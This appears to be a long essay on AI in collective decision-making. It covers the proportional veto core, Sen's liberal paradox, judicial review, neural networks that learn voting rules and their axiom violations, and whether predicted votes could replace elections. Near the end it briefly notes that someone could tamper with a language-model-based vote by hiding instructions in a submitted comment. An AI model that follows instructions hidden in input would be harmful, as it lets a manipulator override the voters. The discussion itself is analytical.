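Polis relies on participants to think of statements that others will accept. Language models can write such statements themselves, and Fish and colleagues developed a framework for this called generative social choice. It aims to produce a short list of statements that represents the population, so that each sizeable group can find its own view there. Such a list suits a report on public opinion, but a group that has to act often needs a single statement.

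In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for that one statement. They criticise the Habermas machine because a slight majority can override everyone else. The machine drafts group statements with a language model and picks a winner with the Schulze method. Its developers found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but only on average.

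Chooi and colleagues propose using the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group with a share $\alpha$ of the voters can block a statement if all its members agree that more than a share $1 - \alpha$ of the possible statements are better. In the earlier example, 51 people ranked three responses A, B, C and 49 ranked them B, C, A. The 49 prefer two thirds of the responses to A, which is more than 51%, so they can block it. Everyone together can block C, because all of them prefer B. Only B is left, although A is the Condorcet winner.

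The veto core does less for the cooperative's older residents, because a veto helps a minority only if somebody has thought of a compromise. When the only options are the playground and the handrails, the 40 can't block the playground, because they prefer only half of the options to it and would need to prefer more than 60%. The 60 need only more than 40%, so they can block the handrails, and the playground wins as usual.

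The set of possible statements therefore matters a great deal. Chooi and colleagues measure shares by how often a language model produces each kind of statement. If the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult. If the model wrote insults more often, the minority would need more voters to block them, so Chooi and colleagues say the model must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

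They also show how to find a suitable statement, within a margin of error $\epsilon$, by sampling some statements and asking some voters for their least favourite. The number of samples grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the margin takes about four times as many, and no method can do much better. On preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far outside the veto core. Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement directly worked well, unless the model was a poor match for the population. Real groups with grievances would be a much harder test than simulated preferences.

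### Rights that no vote may override

None of these methods reliably protects the resident who holds prayer meetings. Adding up preferences by their strength doesn't either, since her 95 neighbours can outweigh her. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, point out that in any weighted sum of goals, a high enough score on one can hide a severe violation of another. They recommend hard constraints for matters such as safety and privacy. The software would discard every option that violates a constraint before comparing the rest.

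Protected choices can conflict even with unanimous preferences, as Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two people he called Prude and Lewd.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
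| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. What each person reads is surely his own business, so Prude should decide whether he or nobody reads the book, and he chooses nobody. Lewd should likewise decide whether he or nobody reads it, and he chooses to read it. Respecting both choices ranks Lewd reading the book above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so a rule that follows unanimous preferences must also rank Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, which makes the ranking circular.

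Sen's theorem shows that no method that works for all possible preferences can always follow unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide one private matter. This matters for reward models because researchers treat respect for unanimous preferences as a minimum requirement, and it conflicts with even this small amount of freedom.

One reply is that people can give up their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would be happier. Sen doubted that this solved the problem, since somebody would have to check what the two men read in private. The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights should not be part of the ranking. In his view, rights settle some matters in advance, and collective choice applies only to what is left. Sen thought that even a unanimous preference should carry less weight when it comes from a wish to interfere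 in somebody else's life.

Nozick's reply is the easiest to build into software. The cooperative could bar its system from collecting opinions on what residents do quietly in their own flats. The system would sometimes miss a bargain that everyone wanted, but that matters much less than keeping the prayer meetings out of collective decisions.

Software also has to recognise when a constraint applies, and it may fail to do so. Bao and colleagues gave four language models 91 invented requests that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information. The models fully recognised and dealt with the difficulty in only 13.7% of their responses. The test was small and artificial, but it suggests that writing down a limit does not ensure that a system will apply it.

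### Courts, legislatures and disagreement about rights

People who agree that rights should limit votes often disagree about what the rights are. Many countries let courts strike down laws that violate rights, and in 2006 Waldron published an influential argument against this. He assumed a society with a working democracy and working courts, where most people take rights seriously but disagree about them in good faith. He argued that courts in such a society are no more likely than elected legislatures to reach the right answer. He contrasted the British Parliament's debates on abortion in the 1960s, which dealt directly with the moral questions, with the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, much of which was about precedent and doctrine.

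His other argument is that judicial review is unfair, because citizens have an equal say in choosing their legislators, while a few judges settle questions of rights for everyone else. Judges also disagree about rights and resolve their disagreements by majority vote, so judicial review still relies on majority decisions but gives the vote to fewer people.

The natural reply, from Madison, is that a majority shouldn't judge its own case. Waldron answered that this applies to any body with the final say, including a court. He also pointed out that the people who lose a vote are often not the people whose rights are at stake, since many people vote to protect rights they will never need. He took the danger of tyranny more seriously when the two groups are the same, and accepted that his argument might not hold for a minority facing lasting prejudice. The cooperative's 40 are close to this exception,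 because most of the people who need the lift lose the votes on it.

The legal scholar Richard Fallon replied in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008) that judicial review can be justified even if courts are no wiser than legislatures. If failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much, a society has reason to let either body block a law, because two bodies are more likely to catch a violation than one. This argument is good when only one side has a right at stake, but weaker when both do. If the prayer meetings started at five in the morning and woke a nurse, a veto that protected the worshipper would let the meetings keep waking the nurse.

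Waldron's objection is stronger against the limits that companies write for AI systems. Elected officials usually help choose judges, who hear both sides and publish their reasons. A company's employees don't have to meet any of these conditions. The principles Anthropic used as its baseline drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives them some standing beyond the company, but the company decided what to take from it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written list is at least easier for the public to understand and debate than the hidden effects of thousands of annotators' choices, though such a list doesn't give the public any power to change the limits.

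Asking the public transfers only part of the decision. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they made many choices themselves. They limited the process to American adults who had heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, removed others as irrelevant or offensive, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions. They set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, which made the models easier to compare but has nothing to do with fairness. They also left conflicts between principles to the model, and disputes about rights usually arise from such conflicts.

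The cooperative could write limits into its bylaws and require 67 votes to change them. This would protect the 40, because the 60 could not abolish the accessibility budget without help. The resident who holds prayer meetings would still be at risk, because 95 neighbours are enough to rewrite any bylaw. She needs a law that the members can't change, and a court or another outside body that can order the software's operator to obey it.

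## What a machine learns when it learns a voting rule

Reserved budgets, vetoes and 67-vote thresholds protect the cooperative's minorities only if its software applies them correctly. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the rule into the program, and a few lines of code can find a plurality, Borda or Copeland winner without error. Researchers train neural networks instead because some rules are too slow to calculate exactly, and because training might produce good rules nobody has thought of. Their experiments also show what a machine learns about a rule when it is trained only on ballots and winners.

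### Learning from ballots and winners

In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) generated random elections with 2 to 99 voters and up to 29 options, and used a program to find each winner under a known rule. A network received the voters' rankings and scored every option, and training adjusted it to score the right winner higher. They trained most of their networks on about 20 million elections.

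An ordinary network has a separate input for each voter, so it has to learn from examples that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot. That is a lot to learn, since 55 voters can line up in about 10⁷³ orders. Anil and Bao therefore used designs whose output doesn't depend on the order of the ballots. In the simplest, DeepSets, the same small network turns each ballot into a list of numbers, the software adds up the lists, and another network picks a winner from the totals. Swapping two ballots leaves the totals unchanged, so the design guarantees anonymity. Networks of this kind trained on elections with fewer than 100 voters still found the Borda winner 95% to 99% of the time in elections with 150 to 199.

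| Rule | Best network that ignores order | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 99% | 95% |
| Kemeny | 94% | 76% |
| Copeland | 83% | 81% |
| Maximin | 80% | 75% |

Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. The Kemeny rule elects the option at the top of the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences. Checking every ranking is easy with three options, but ten options have 3.6 million rankings and 29 have about 9 × 10³⁰. Anil and Bao therefore limited their Kemeny elections to ten options, which may be why the networks did better on Kemeny than on Copeland.

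Plurality and Borda are probably easy because they only add up points, which the middle step of DeepSets already does. For Copeland, the network has to keep a separate total for each pair of options (406 pairs if there are 29 options) and then determine whether each total is above or below half the ballots. A single ballot can change the result for a pair and change the winner. Anil and Bao cite a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that a learner needs relatively few examples for rules based on points, but can need exponentially many for rules based on pairwise comparisons.

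Other experiments show a similar pattern. Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe a study by Kujawska and colleagues, with 25 voters and 20 options, in which networks predicted Borda winners with up to 99% accuracy but reached only 85% for Kemeny and 89% for Dodgson. (Dodgson's rule elects the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on ballots to become the Condorcet winner.) They also describe an experiment by Burka and colleagues, with seven voters and three options, in which a network trained on plurality winners matched plurality 86% of the time and Borda 95% of the time. Learning systems seem to drift towards the Borda count, which RLHF can apply without anyone choosing it.

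Anil and Bao also tested their networks on real rankings of sushi, films and puzzles, and accuracy was at least 96% for every rule. They think random elections are harder because the results are less clear-cut. If so, a network that copies a rule is least reliable in close votes, which people are likely to dispute.

### Right winners without the rule's principles

Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether accurate networks had learned a rule by changing ballots in ways that shouldn't matter. They trained three types of network on plurality, Borda and Copeland winners: an ordinary network, one designed for images, and one that averages the ballots and so is anonymous by design. For each test profile, they reassigned the ballots among the voters 50 times to test anonymity, or renamed the options 50 times to test neutrality. A single inconsistent answer counted as a violation.

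The ballot-averaging network matched plurality in 95.4% of random elections but violated neutrality in 19.5% of them, which plurality never does. The other two types of network often violated anonymity as well. All the networks respected unanimous preferences. Hornischer and Terzopoulou point out that these results can seem surprisingly bad, because such an accurate network should have learned the idea behind the rule, or surprisingly good, because passing requires 50 consistent answers instead of one correct one.

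A small flaw can produce such a gap. Suppose the cooperative takes on a 101st member, so that a vote between two options can't tie, and trains a network to imitate majority rule. The network adds up the votes but counts Vera's twice and ignores Omar's. This changes the result only if the true count is 51 to 50, with Omar on the winning side and Vera on the losing side.

If everyone votes at random, that happens in 4% of elections, so the network is right 96% of the time. If each member independently has a 60% chance of preferring the playground, it is right 99.5% of the time. Yet it always ignores Omar's vote. Reassigning the same ballots to different members makes the flaw easier to find, because the network gets every 51 to 50 result wrong under some arrangement. With random votes, 16% of elections end 51 to 50. A designer who looked only at accuracy might well approve the network, and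 Omar would have no way of knowing that his vote made no difference.

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules and auctions, An and Du (2026) link such violations to changes in the kind of election a network faces. Such changes may make the violations worse, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested their networks on the same kinds of profiles they had trained them on. Another explanation in the review seems more likely to apply here, which is that ordinary training corrects one answer at a time, while axioms concern how a network's answers to different profiles relate to each other.

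In another experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou added such comparisons to the training data, using copies of profiles with the voters reordered or with the options and the winner renamed. The copies didn't reliably reduce violations more than the same number of new profiles did, and for some networks they were often worse. But renamed copies could help designers who have few real elections to learn from, because two of the three types of network were almost as accurate with 10% original profiles and 90% renamed copies as with only original ones.

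### When the axioms are the target

In their last experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou stopped showing the networks any winners and instead trained them to minimize penalties for violating axioms. The penalty for anonymity, for example, grows with the difference between a network's outputs before and after the voters are reordered. Arrow's theorem rules out zero penalty on every axiom, so they aimed to get as close as possible.

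The table shows the share of random profiles on which each rule met an axiom, counting only profiles where the axiom applied. All the rules met the Pareto condition every time. Stable Voting is a recent rule that always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Elects the Condorcet winner | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | 28.5% |
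| Borda | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 37.2% |
| Copeland | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.0% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43.0% |
| Best network | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary network | 77.8% | 75.8% | 92.5% | 39.5% |

The best network did better overall than the three classic rules and nearly as well as Stable Voting. It was also a new rule, since its winners differed from those of each established rule at least about 9% of the time.

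Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that networks do learn to vote with principles when the principles are the training target. That seems too generous for anonymity and neutrality, because the best network got its perfect scores on both from its design. It averages the ballots, and it runs every renamed version of the profile (up to 120 for five options) and averages the answers. The ordinary network was trained with a penalty for violating anonymity and still violated it in 22% of profiles. Building an important axiom into the network's design is safer than training for it.

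The new rule is also hard to explain to someone who loses under it. In one example with eight voters and five options, the network elected an option with three first places and two second places, while the Borda count, Copeland and Stable Voting all elected another option. Under Borda, supporters of the losing option could see that it had lost by 20 points to 21. The network scored its winner at 0.51 and the runner-up at 0.49. An option needs more than 0.5 to win, and nobody can say why the runner-up fell short.

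### Learned rules for committees

Many elections fill several seats at once. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often rules for choosing committees violate 13 axioms in practice, rather than whether they can. In each of many artificial elections with 50 voters and five to seven candidates, they searched every possible committee for the one that violated the fewest axioms. They then trained neural networks to predict that committee without the search.

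One of the axioms, Dummett's condition, would protect the cooperative's 40 older residents. Suppose the members elect a board of five. The older residents are two fifths of the voters, so if they all rank the same two candidates at the top, both candidates should get seats. Another axiom favours majorities by requiring that a committee win if each of its members would beat every outsider head to head.

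| Rule, with seven candidates | Average violations, all 13 axioms | Violations of the Condorcet axiom | Violations of Dummett's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 1.7% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| Borda | 2.1% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8% | 44.2% | 0% |
| Random committee | 23.7% | 84.5% | 32.6% |

The learned rule had the lowest average violation rate of the rules tested, though an exhaustive search could get as low as 0.9%. But the 40 would be safer with the single transferable vote, which transfers votes a winning candidate doesn't need and never violated Dummett's condition. An average over 13 axioms gives shutting out a minority the same weight as passing over a committee that the majority prefers. The designers make that judgment before training starts, when they choose the axioms and weight them equally.

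Training on easier axioms as well as the strongest ones reduced violations. Caiata and colleagues also trained networks on only six of the 13 axioms, chosen because meeting them implies meeting the rest. These networks violated even those six more often than networks trained on all 13 did, at a rate of 6.9% compared with 2.8%. No committee can always satisfy the strongest axioms, so including the weaker ones may help the network learn what it can still get right.

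The networks did less well on real ballots. They made about a third as many violations as random committees (10.2% of cases against 30.3%), compared with about a fourteenth as many on artificial profiles. Caiata and colleagues also consider the networks too opaque for settings where people need to understand the rule. As an alternative, they looked for a better set of points than Borda's, and after a fairly short search found some that usually did slightly better. This seems more useful for a cooperative, because members could print the points on the ballot and check the count themselves.

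Researchers can also train a network to maximise benefit. Anil and Bao gave artificial voters numerical utilities but showed the networks only the rankings. The best network picked the option with the highest total utility in 69% of random elections, compared with 56% for Borda and 42% for plurality. A points-based rule that theorists had already identified as best for total utility managed 65%. It can come second on this measure because it maximises average benefit rather than the chance of picking the best option. On a measure that also takes account of equality, for which no best rule is known, a network reached 66% and Borda 58%. Networks may therefore help most when designers know what they want from a rule but nobody has worked out which rule provides it.

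### Proving what a learned rule will do

Testing a network on a sample of profiles can't establish that it always obeys an axiom. If it passes on 400 random profiles, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.7%, and that estimate holds only for profiles of the same kind. In small cases, a computer could check every profile. With three options there are six possible rankings, and an anonymous network's output depends only on how many of the 100 members submitted each one, which leaves about 97 million profiles to check. With five options there are about 10⁶⁴, so a guarantee would have to come from a mathematical proof.

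In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) prove that their design is anonymous and neutral. They represent an election as a diagram with a line from each voter to each candidate, labelled with the voter's score for that candidate. The network applies the same calculations to every voter and the same calculations to every candidate, so it cannot favour anyone by name. It also works with more candidates than it was trained on. To guarantee that a Condorcet winner wins, the software can discard all candidates except the smallest group whose members each beat every candidate outside it.

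This doesn't make the network accurate. It was trained on elections with at most ten candidates, and with 20 it matched Borda every time, Copeland 78% of the time and the single transferable vote only 49% of the time. Borda is easy to match because the network receives rankings as Borda scores and only has to add them up. The single transferable vote eliminates candidates one at a time, so an early mistake can change every later step. Designers need to check accuracy and axioms separately, because a network can treat all voters and candidates alike and still name the wrong winner half the time, while the network that ignored Omar could be right 99.5% of the time.

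Li and colleagues also trained their network against strategic voters. A second network altered the ballots of about 20% of the electorate to get those voters better results, while the voting network learned to keep total benefit high. This worked fairly well whether the strategic voters knew only their own preferences or everyone's. If they knew how an honest vote would turn out, they could still exploit the rule in some cases. Polls published before a vote may give strategic voters something close to this information.

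For most axioms, nobody yet has a general method for proving that a learned voting rule satisfies them. An and Du list this as an open problem and note that researchers have certified learned auctions only in restricted settings. Another open problem is whether a rule keeps its properties when the electorate changes, for example when a new bloc of voters arrives. They also ask who should choose the axioms and their weights, and how people could contest that choice. A proof that the committee network always minimises average violations wouldn't help the cooperative's 40 if they object to using an average.

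### Inferring which procedure people accept

A certificate would also not show that the members had agreed to the rule. The accepted rule is hard to infer from past results because different rules usually give the same result. Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared Stable Voting with Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. The two rules chose exactly the same winners in 95.7% of 10,000 random profiles. At that rate, a learner would need to see 69 elections to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one where the rules disagree.

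In practice it would need far more. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and fewer than 1% of public elections lack one, so the learner might need about 360 public elections to tell the rules apart. The cooperative's ten yearly questions would never be enough, because each has only two options, and all of these rules then follow the majority. The rules would first differ when the members faced three or more options and their preferences formed a cycle, and past votes would not show the software what to do.

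*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked people which compromises they found acceptable, to compare two ways of combining the preferences of different groups. One adds up each option's value to the groups, and the other multiplies the values. Suppose two equally large groups value one plan at 9 and 2, and another at 5 and 5. The unequal plan has the higher sum, 11 to 10, but the equal plan has the higher product, 25 to 18. People strongly preferred the compromises with the higher product. Language models' judgments differed from people's in important ways, so a designer couldn't safely ask a model what people would accept.

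This is evidence against adding up benefits, which is a common default. But the result of multiplying depends on where each scale starts. If the second group's values were 12 and 15 instead of 2 and 5, the difference between the plans would be the same, but multiplying would favour the unequal plan, by 108 to 75. Also, people who judge a compromise between other groups have nothing to lose themselves.

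Participatory budgeting gives evidence from people with something at stake. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, which draws on the vote in Aarau, reports that people preferred proportional methods and found them fairer, even when they didn't win. The losers' approval is stronger evidence of acceptance than the winners'. But equal shares also funded more projects in Aarau than the greedy rule would have, so voters may have liked it partly because more projects won. The cooperative can't fund more projects when it must choose between one playground and one set of handrails.

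Even good surveys lead to a regress. Suppose 60 members say they want simple majority rule and 40 say they want a rule that requires 67 votes. To decide which rule the cooperative accepts, the software has to combine these answers, and for that it needs a rule. If it uses simple majority, simple majority wins by 60 to 40. If the 67-vote rule is already in force and the software applies it, 60 votes aren't enough to replace it. Each rule keeps itself in place, as the rules for the vote on the monthly charge did. A further survey on how to combine the answers would have the same problem.

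People usually stop the regress without a vote. They join a cooperative that already has bylaws, or they found one by all signing the same document. Either can be a reasonable basis for a procedure, particularly if members are free to leave, but software can't calculate what people did or agreed to from their preferences. It could report that 60 members favour one rule and 40 another, but if it then adopted one of them, it would be making a constitutional decision for the cooperative.

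### Outside the preference profile

All of these networks start from a finished set of ballots. By then, somebody has decided whether subtenants may vote, whether a member in hospital can vote by post, and what goes on the ballot, which alone can change the winner. Anil and Bao trained only on complete rankings, and for most rules they removed elections that ended in a tie. Real elections need rules for ties and for incomplete or illegible ballots, and these are often what people argue about after a close vote.

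A recount is another part of the procedure that a network can't imitate, because running the network again on the same data gives the same answer without checking it. If the cooperative counts paper ballots by the Borda rule, any member who doubts the result can reread the ballots and repeat the count with a pencil. She can't repeat the computation of a network with ten million parameters by hand. The cooperative could publish the ballots and check the network's result with an ordinary program, but if the rule is easy to compute, that program would make the network unnecessary.

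Members can also change an electoral procedure. Burlington's voters repealed the instant runoff in 2010, the year after it failed to elect the Condorcet winner as mayor. A network trained on the city's earlier results would have kept applying the instant runoff. To retrain it, somebody would have to label new examples with the winners under the new rule, which they would already need to know. The repeal was also decided by a vote, with its own rules for who could propose a change and how many votes it needed, and a record of ballots and winners doesn't include those rules.

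## Whether a predicted vote can replace a vote

A record of ballots and winners leaves out recounts, repeals and arguments about who may vote. Someone who cares only about results could reply that none of this matters as long as the software always picks the option the members would have voted for.

Isaac Asimov's short story *Franchise* (1955) is set in a country that has accepted this reply. In the story's 2008, Americans no longer vote. A computer called Multivac selects one man, an Indiana shop clerk named Norman Muller, and asks him about things like the price of eggs. It uses his answers and its other data to calculate who would have won every election in the country. Muller never names a candidate, but he ends the day proud that the nation has voted through him.

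The argument for replacing elections this way runs as follows:

1. A good enough model gives the result that the vote would have given.
2. Elections are justified because their results match what citizens want.
3. So a good enough model can stand in for an election.

Existing systems predict individual ballots far less accurately than Multivac does. Assuming perfect prediction is still useful because it shows which objections would remain even if the software improved.

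### Which vote the software predicts

A vote usually follows a campaign, during which people change their minds. Suppose 60 of the cooperative's members want the playground today and 40 want the handrails. If they held a meeting, a physiotherapist who lives on the third floor would describe what happens to 80-year-olds who fall on stairs. Fifteen of the 60 would change sides, and the handrails would win by 55 to 45.

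If the software acts on what members want today, it buys the playground, even though a vote after the meeting would have chosen the handrails. If it acts on that predicted vote, it buys the handrails, and 60 people get something they don't want because of arguments they have never heard. The board can tell them only that they would have agreed to it.

The vote might not have had a single possible result. The physiotherapist might have had flu that evening, or the chair might have let an angry parent speak last. If accidents like these can decide a close vote, the designers have to choose which hypothetical meeting the system should predict. This matters less when people have held firm views for years, for example about where the bins go, because a perfect prediction and a vote would then give the same result.

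Abolishing votes would also change what there is to predict. Members read the heating report partly because they will have to vote on it. After ten years without a vote, fewer of them might have an opinion about heating for the software to predict, however accurate it is.

### Predictions that shape preferences

Announcing a prediction can also change the opinions it predicts. Suppose 42 members firmly want the handrails, 38 firmly want the playground, and 20 will back whichever project they think is winning. If the software announces that the handrails are ahead, they end up with 62 supporters. If it announces that the playground is ahead, the playground ends up with 58. Either announcement would prove correct, so whoever writes it can choose the winner without hurting the software's accuracy record.

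*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in models of individual people. In its example, a clinic's software predicts that a patient will drop out of therapy. The staff become more guarded with him, he trusts them less, and he drops out.

People can also shape preferences on purpose. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys ways to manipulate an AI system that follows society's combined values, including some extreme examples. His definition of manipulation covers any action that changes those combined values so that the system does what the manipulator wants.

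| What the manipulator changes | While designing the system | Once the system is running |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | give only allies a say | kill rivals |
| What values the system finds | ask loaded questions | forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How the system combines values | draw the districts to suit oneself | no separate method |

If a system follows the values of everyone now alive, people can increase agreement with their own views by killing their opponents. The cooperative's board could legally change whose values are counted by letting every empty flat to a family with children. A designer may not have to break any ethical rule to favour her own view either. Baum points out that there are several defensible ways to decide who counts and how to combine their values, so she can work out which one favours her view and then defend it on principle.

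Most of his evidence comes from elections, including gerrymandering and the sham votes that authoritarian governments hold, so it isn't a reason to trust elections completely. But a perfect predictor would make manipulation much easier. Its operator could test a thousand messages on simulated members, then send real members the one that changed the most votes. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that a very accurate model of a person's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous than a poor one. The argument for replacement therefore requires the same accuracy that an operator would need to produce the preferences she wants.

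Teachers and campaigners try to change people's values, so banning every such attempt isn't an option. Somebody has to decide which influences are acceptable. Baum argues that society's combined values can't settle this, because the decision affects what those values are.

### The secret ballot

Predicting each person's vote also creates a record of it. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that AI has already weakened ballot secrecy, one of the main protections voters have. Secrecy stops neighbours from shunning people for how they voted, and employers and landlords from punishing them. It no longer protects everyone, because companies can infer some people's past votes from their personal data. One model they cite was 82.5% accurate in predicting whom Facebook users would vote for in the 2016 US presidential election. Accuracy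 is higher for people who fit a stereotype.

Their main example is a tenant called Mary, who lives in a block of flats for devout Catholics and hides her progressive views from her neighbours. After a referendum on banning same-sex marriage, her landlord pays a data company to find out how his tenants voted. It reports a 92% chance that Mary voted against the ban. In one version, the landlord tells the other tenants, who stop speaking to her, and she moves out within three months. In another, he keeps the report to himself and evicts her on a trivial pretext. Laws against political discrimination wouldn't have helped much, since they don't stop neighbours from shunning someone and a landlord can usually find another excuse to evict.

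Mainz and colleagues limit their argument to votes already cast and leave vote buying aside. A vote buyer can't rely on a prediction to check that the seller voted as agreed, because people don't always vote as their profiles suggest. But if the prediction replaced the vote, anyone who saw a voter's entry in the system would know exactly how it had counted her, and a buyer could pay on that evidence.

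The polling booth also lets Mary vote against the views she has to pretend to hold at home. Software that predicts her vote from her behaviour might treat those views as her real ones and count her on the wrong side. If it is accurate enough to infer her real opinion, it produces the information she was trying to hide.

Engineers could perhaps design the system to add up the predictions without letting anyone see them, but then Mary couldn't check hers. Paper ballots avoid this problem because she marks her own, and observers from both sides can count the ballots, which have no names on them.

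Ordinary elections don't fully protect Mary either, since the landlord in the example got his information after a secret vote. Replacing the vote with a prediction would make his informed guess an official record.

### Correspondence and influence

The objections so far concern whether a prediction would match a fair vote and what obtaining that prediction would require. The argument also assumes that an election is justified because its result matches what citizens want. The philosopher Niko Kolodny questions this in two essays, *Rule Over None* (2014), where he distinguishes correspondence from influence. A decision corresponds to a person's will if it matches what she chose or judged best. She has influence if her choice or judgment helps to bring the decision about.

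If a member sleeps through the meeting and her favourite option wins, she has correspondence without influence. If she attends and votes for the losing side, she has had a chance to influence the result but gets no correspondence. A perfect predictor gives everybody as much correspondence as the vote would have, but that isn't enough if influence matters too.

Multivac would have named a different winner if people had wanted one, so a defender could say that people do influence it. The same is true of a dictator who always chooses to do what most people want, but his subjects can't make him continue. Members of the cooperative would be in a similar position if the operator could change the software without their consent.

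It's harder to say why influence matters, since one person's vote in a large election has almost no chance of changing the result. Kolodny argues that if some people have more influence over common decisions than others do, the others become their social inferiors, and that an equal vote helps prevent this.

Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, tests this answer on the algocrat, a machine that goes beyond carrying out preferences and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. Those who value democracy only for its good results would have to welcome the algocrat if it produced better ones. Lechterman thinks that people who value democracy for its equality might have to accept it too. The algocrat isn't anyone's neighbour and doesn't expect privileges, so nobody becomes another person's inferior by obeying it.

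Lechterman is left with the reply that people have an interest in seeing their society as something they made themselves. Even if a machine served their interests perfectly, they could feel like strangers in the world it ran. He doesn't claim to know how much weight this interest should have, and suspects many people would give it up for a large enough reduction in injustice.

His example leaves out the people who build and maintain the machine. They choose its data, repair it and can switch it off, which gives them far more influence than anyone else. The argument from equality fails only against a machine that nobody controls, so it is still a good argument against any system that people are likely to build.

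### Six values

Elections may also serve several purposes at once. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) list six values that democratic institutions serve and consider what would happen to those values if AI stand-ins represented voters and worked well.

| Value | How voting serves it | With a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | everyone has an equal right to contribute to decisions about the use of power | votes still weigh the same, but nobody contributes |
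| Authorisation | citizens give power to those who act for them and hold them to account | lost, unless people can vote to remove the system |
| Participation | people develop civic virtues by taking part in politics | largely lost |
| Conciliation | rivals look for compromises, and losers have a reason to accept defeat | badly weakened |
| Transformation | people change their views by dealing with those who disagree | the software may predict the change, but it doesn't happen |
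| Collective intelligence | decisions draw on what many different people know | partly kept |

Lazar and Manuali's objections to such stand-ins concern the last four values. The entries for equality and authorisation follow from their definitions of those values.

The clearest loss from replacing votes with predictions is participation, though not everybody would miss it. A nurse with two children may be glad to skip ten meetings a year. She could still argue with her neighbours and sign petitions, but she would have less reason to.

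The loss of transformation is less obvious, because software could survey people repeatedly and keep up with their changing views. Lazar and Manuali reply that part of the value lies in changing one's mind because of somebody else. Suppose a father votes to repair the lift after the woman upstairs tells him what it is like to be stuck at home for a week, and the two are on better terms afterwards. If software predicted his change of mind and had the lift repaired, she would still get her lift, but he wouldn't have learned what her week was like.

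Collective intelligence depends on what people do before the vote as well as on the final count, so correlated errors, which affect the jury theorem, are not a predictor's only problem. Political opponents have a reason to find information that helps their side. A member who wants the lift repaired might find an inspection report that everyone else had forgotten. Politics also produces proposals that aren't a midpoint between existing opinions. A model that only predicts votes on a given list of options can't supply such information or proposals. Lazar and Manuali suggest that AI representatives might do so if they had a virtual political sphere of their own, which would require far more than an accurate model of each voter.

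They also say that all six values matter much more for decisions about the state's use of force than for decisions about how polite a chatbot should be. The cooperative could reasonably let software choose the colour of the stairwell but require a vote before selling the building.

### What the losers can check

A procedure for settling conflicts has to give the losing side a reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali argue that it must therefore be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with constitutional protection for minorities and basic rights meets this standard. Everybody understands it, and losing voters who watch the count can see they lost. Lazar and Manuali accept that the reason to accept the result is weaker for a persistent minority.

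*Should AI Systems Carry Out Majority Preference or Learn How Elections Work?* argues that language models probably can't meet the standard and probably never will. Nobody can follow how the model got from people's opinions to its verdict, and running it again may give a different one. The losers also can't rule out that somebody tampered with it, perhaps by hiding instructions to the model in a submitted comment.

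Perfect accuracy wouldn't solve this, because the 40 have no way of knowing that the software is perfect. They could test it by holding a real vote from time to time and comparing the results. But if the software got one result in 20 wrong and the cooperative held one test vote a year, it would take 59 years to have a 95% chance of catching a mistake. A country with thousands of local decisions could test such a system much faster.

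Requiring every loser to understand the procedure may be too strict. Many people accept elections with counting rules they couldn't carry out themselves. They rely on experts and rival parties to check the count and complain if something is wrong. A predictor could earn some trust in the same way, but if its software is opaque, even the experts don't know how it reached its predictions.

The cooperative could show each member her own predicted vote. This would be a far better check than one test vote a year, since it could reveal errors in any of the 100 predictions on every question. But if members can correct a prediction before the count, it is a draft ballot, and they vote by correcting or confirming it.

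### Groups that form around a problem

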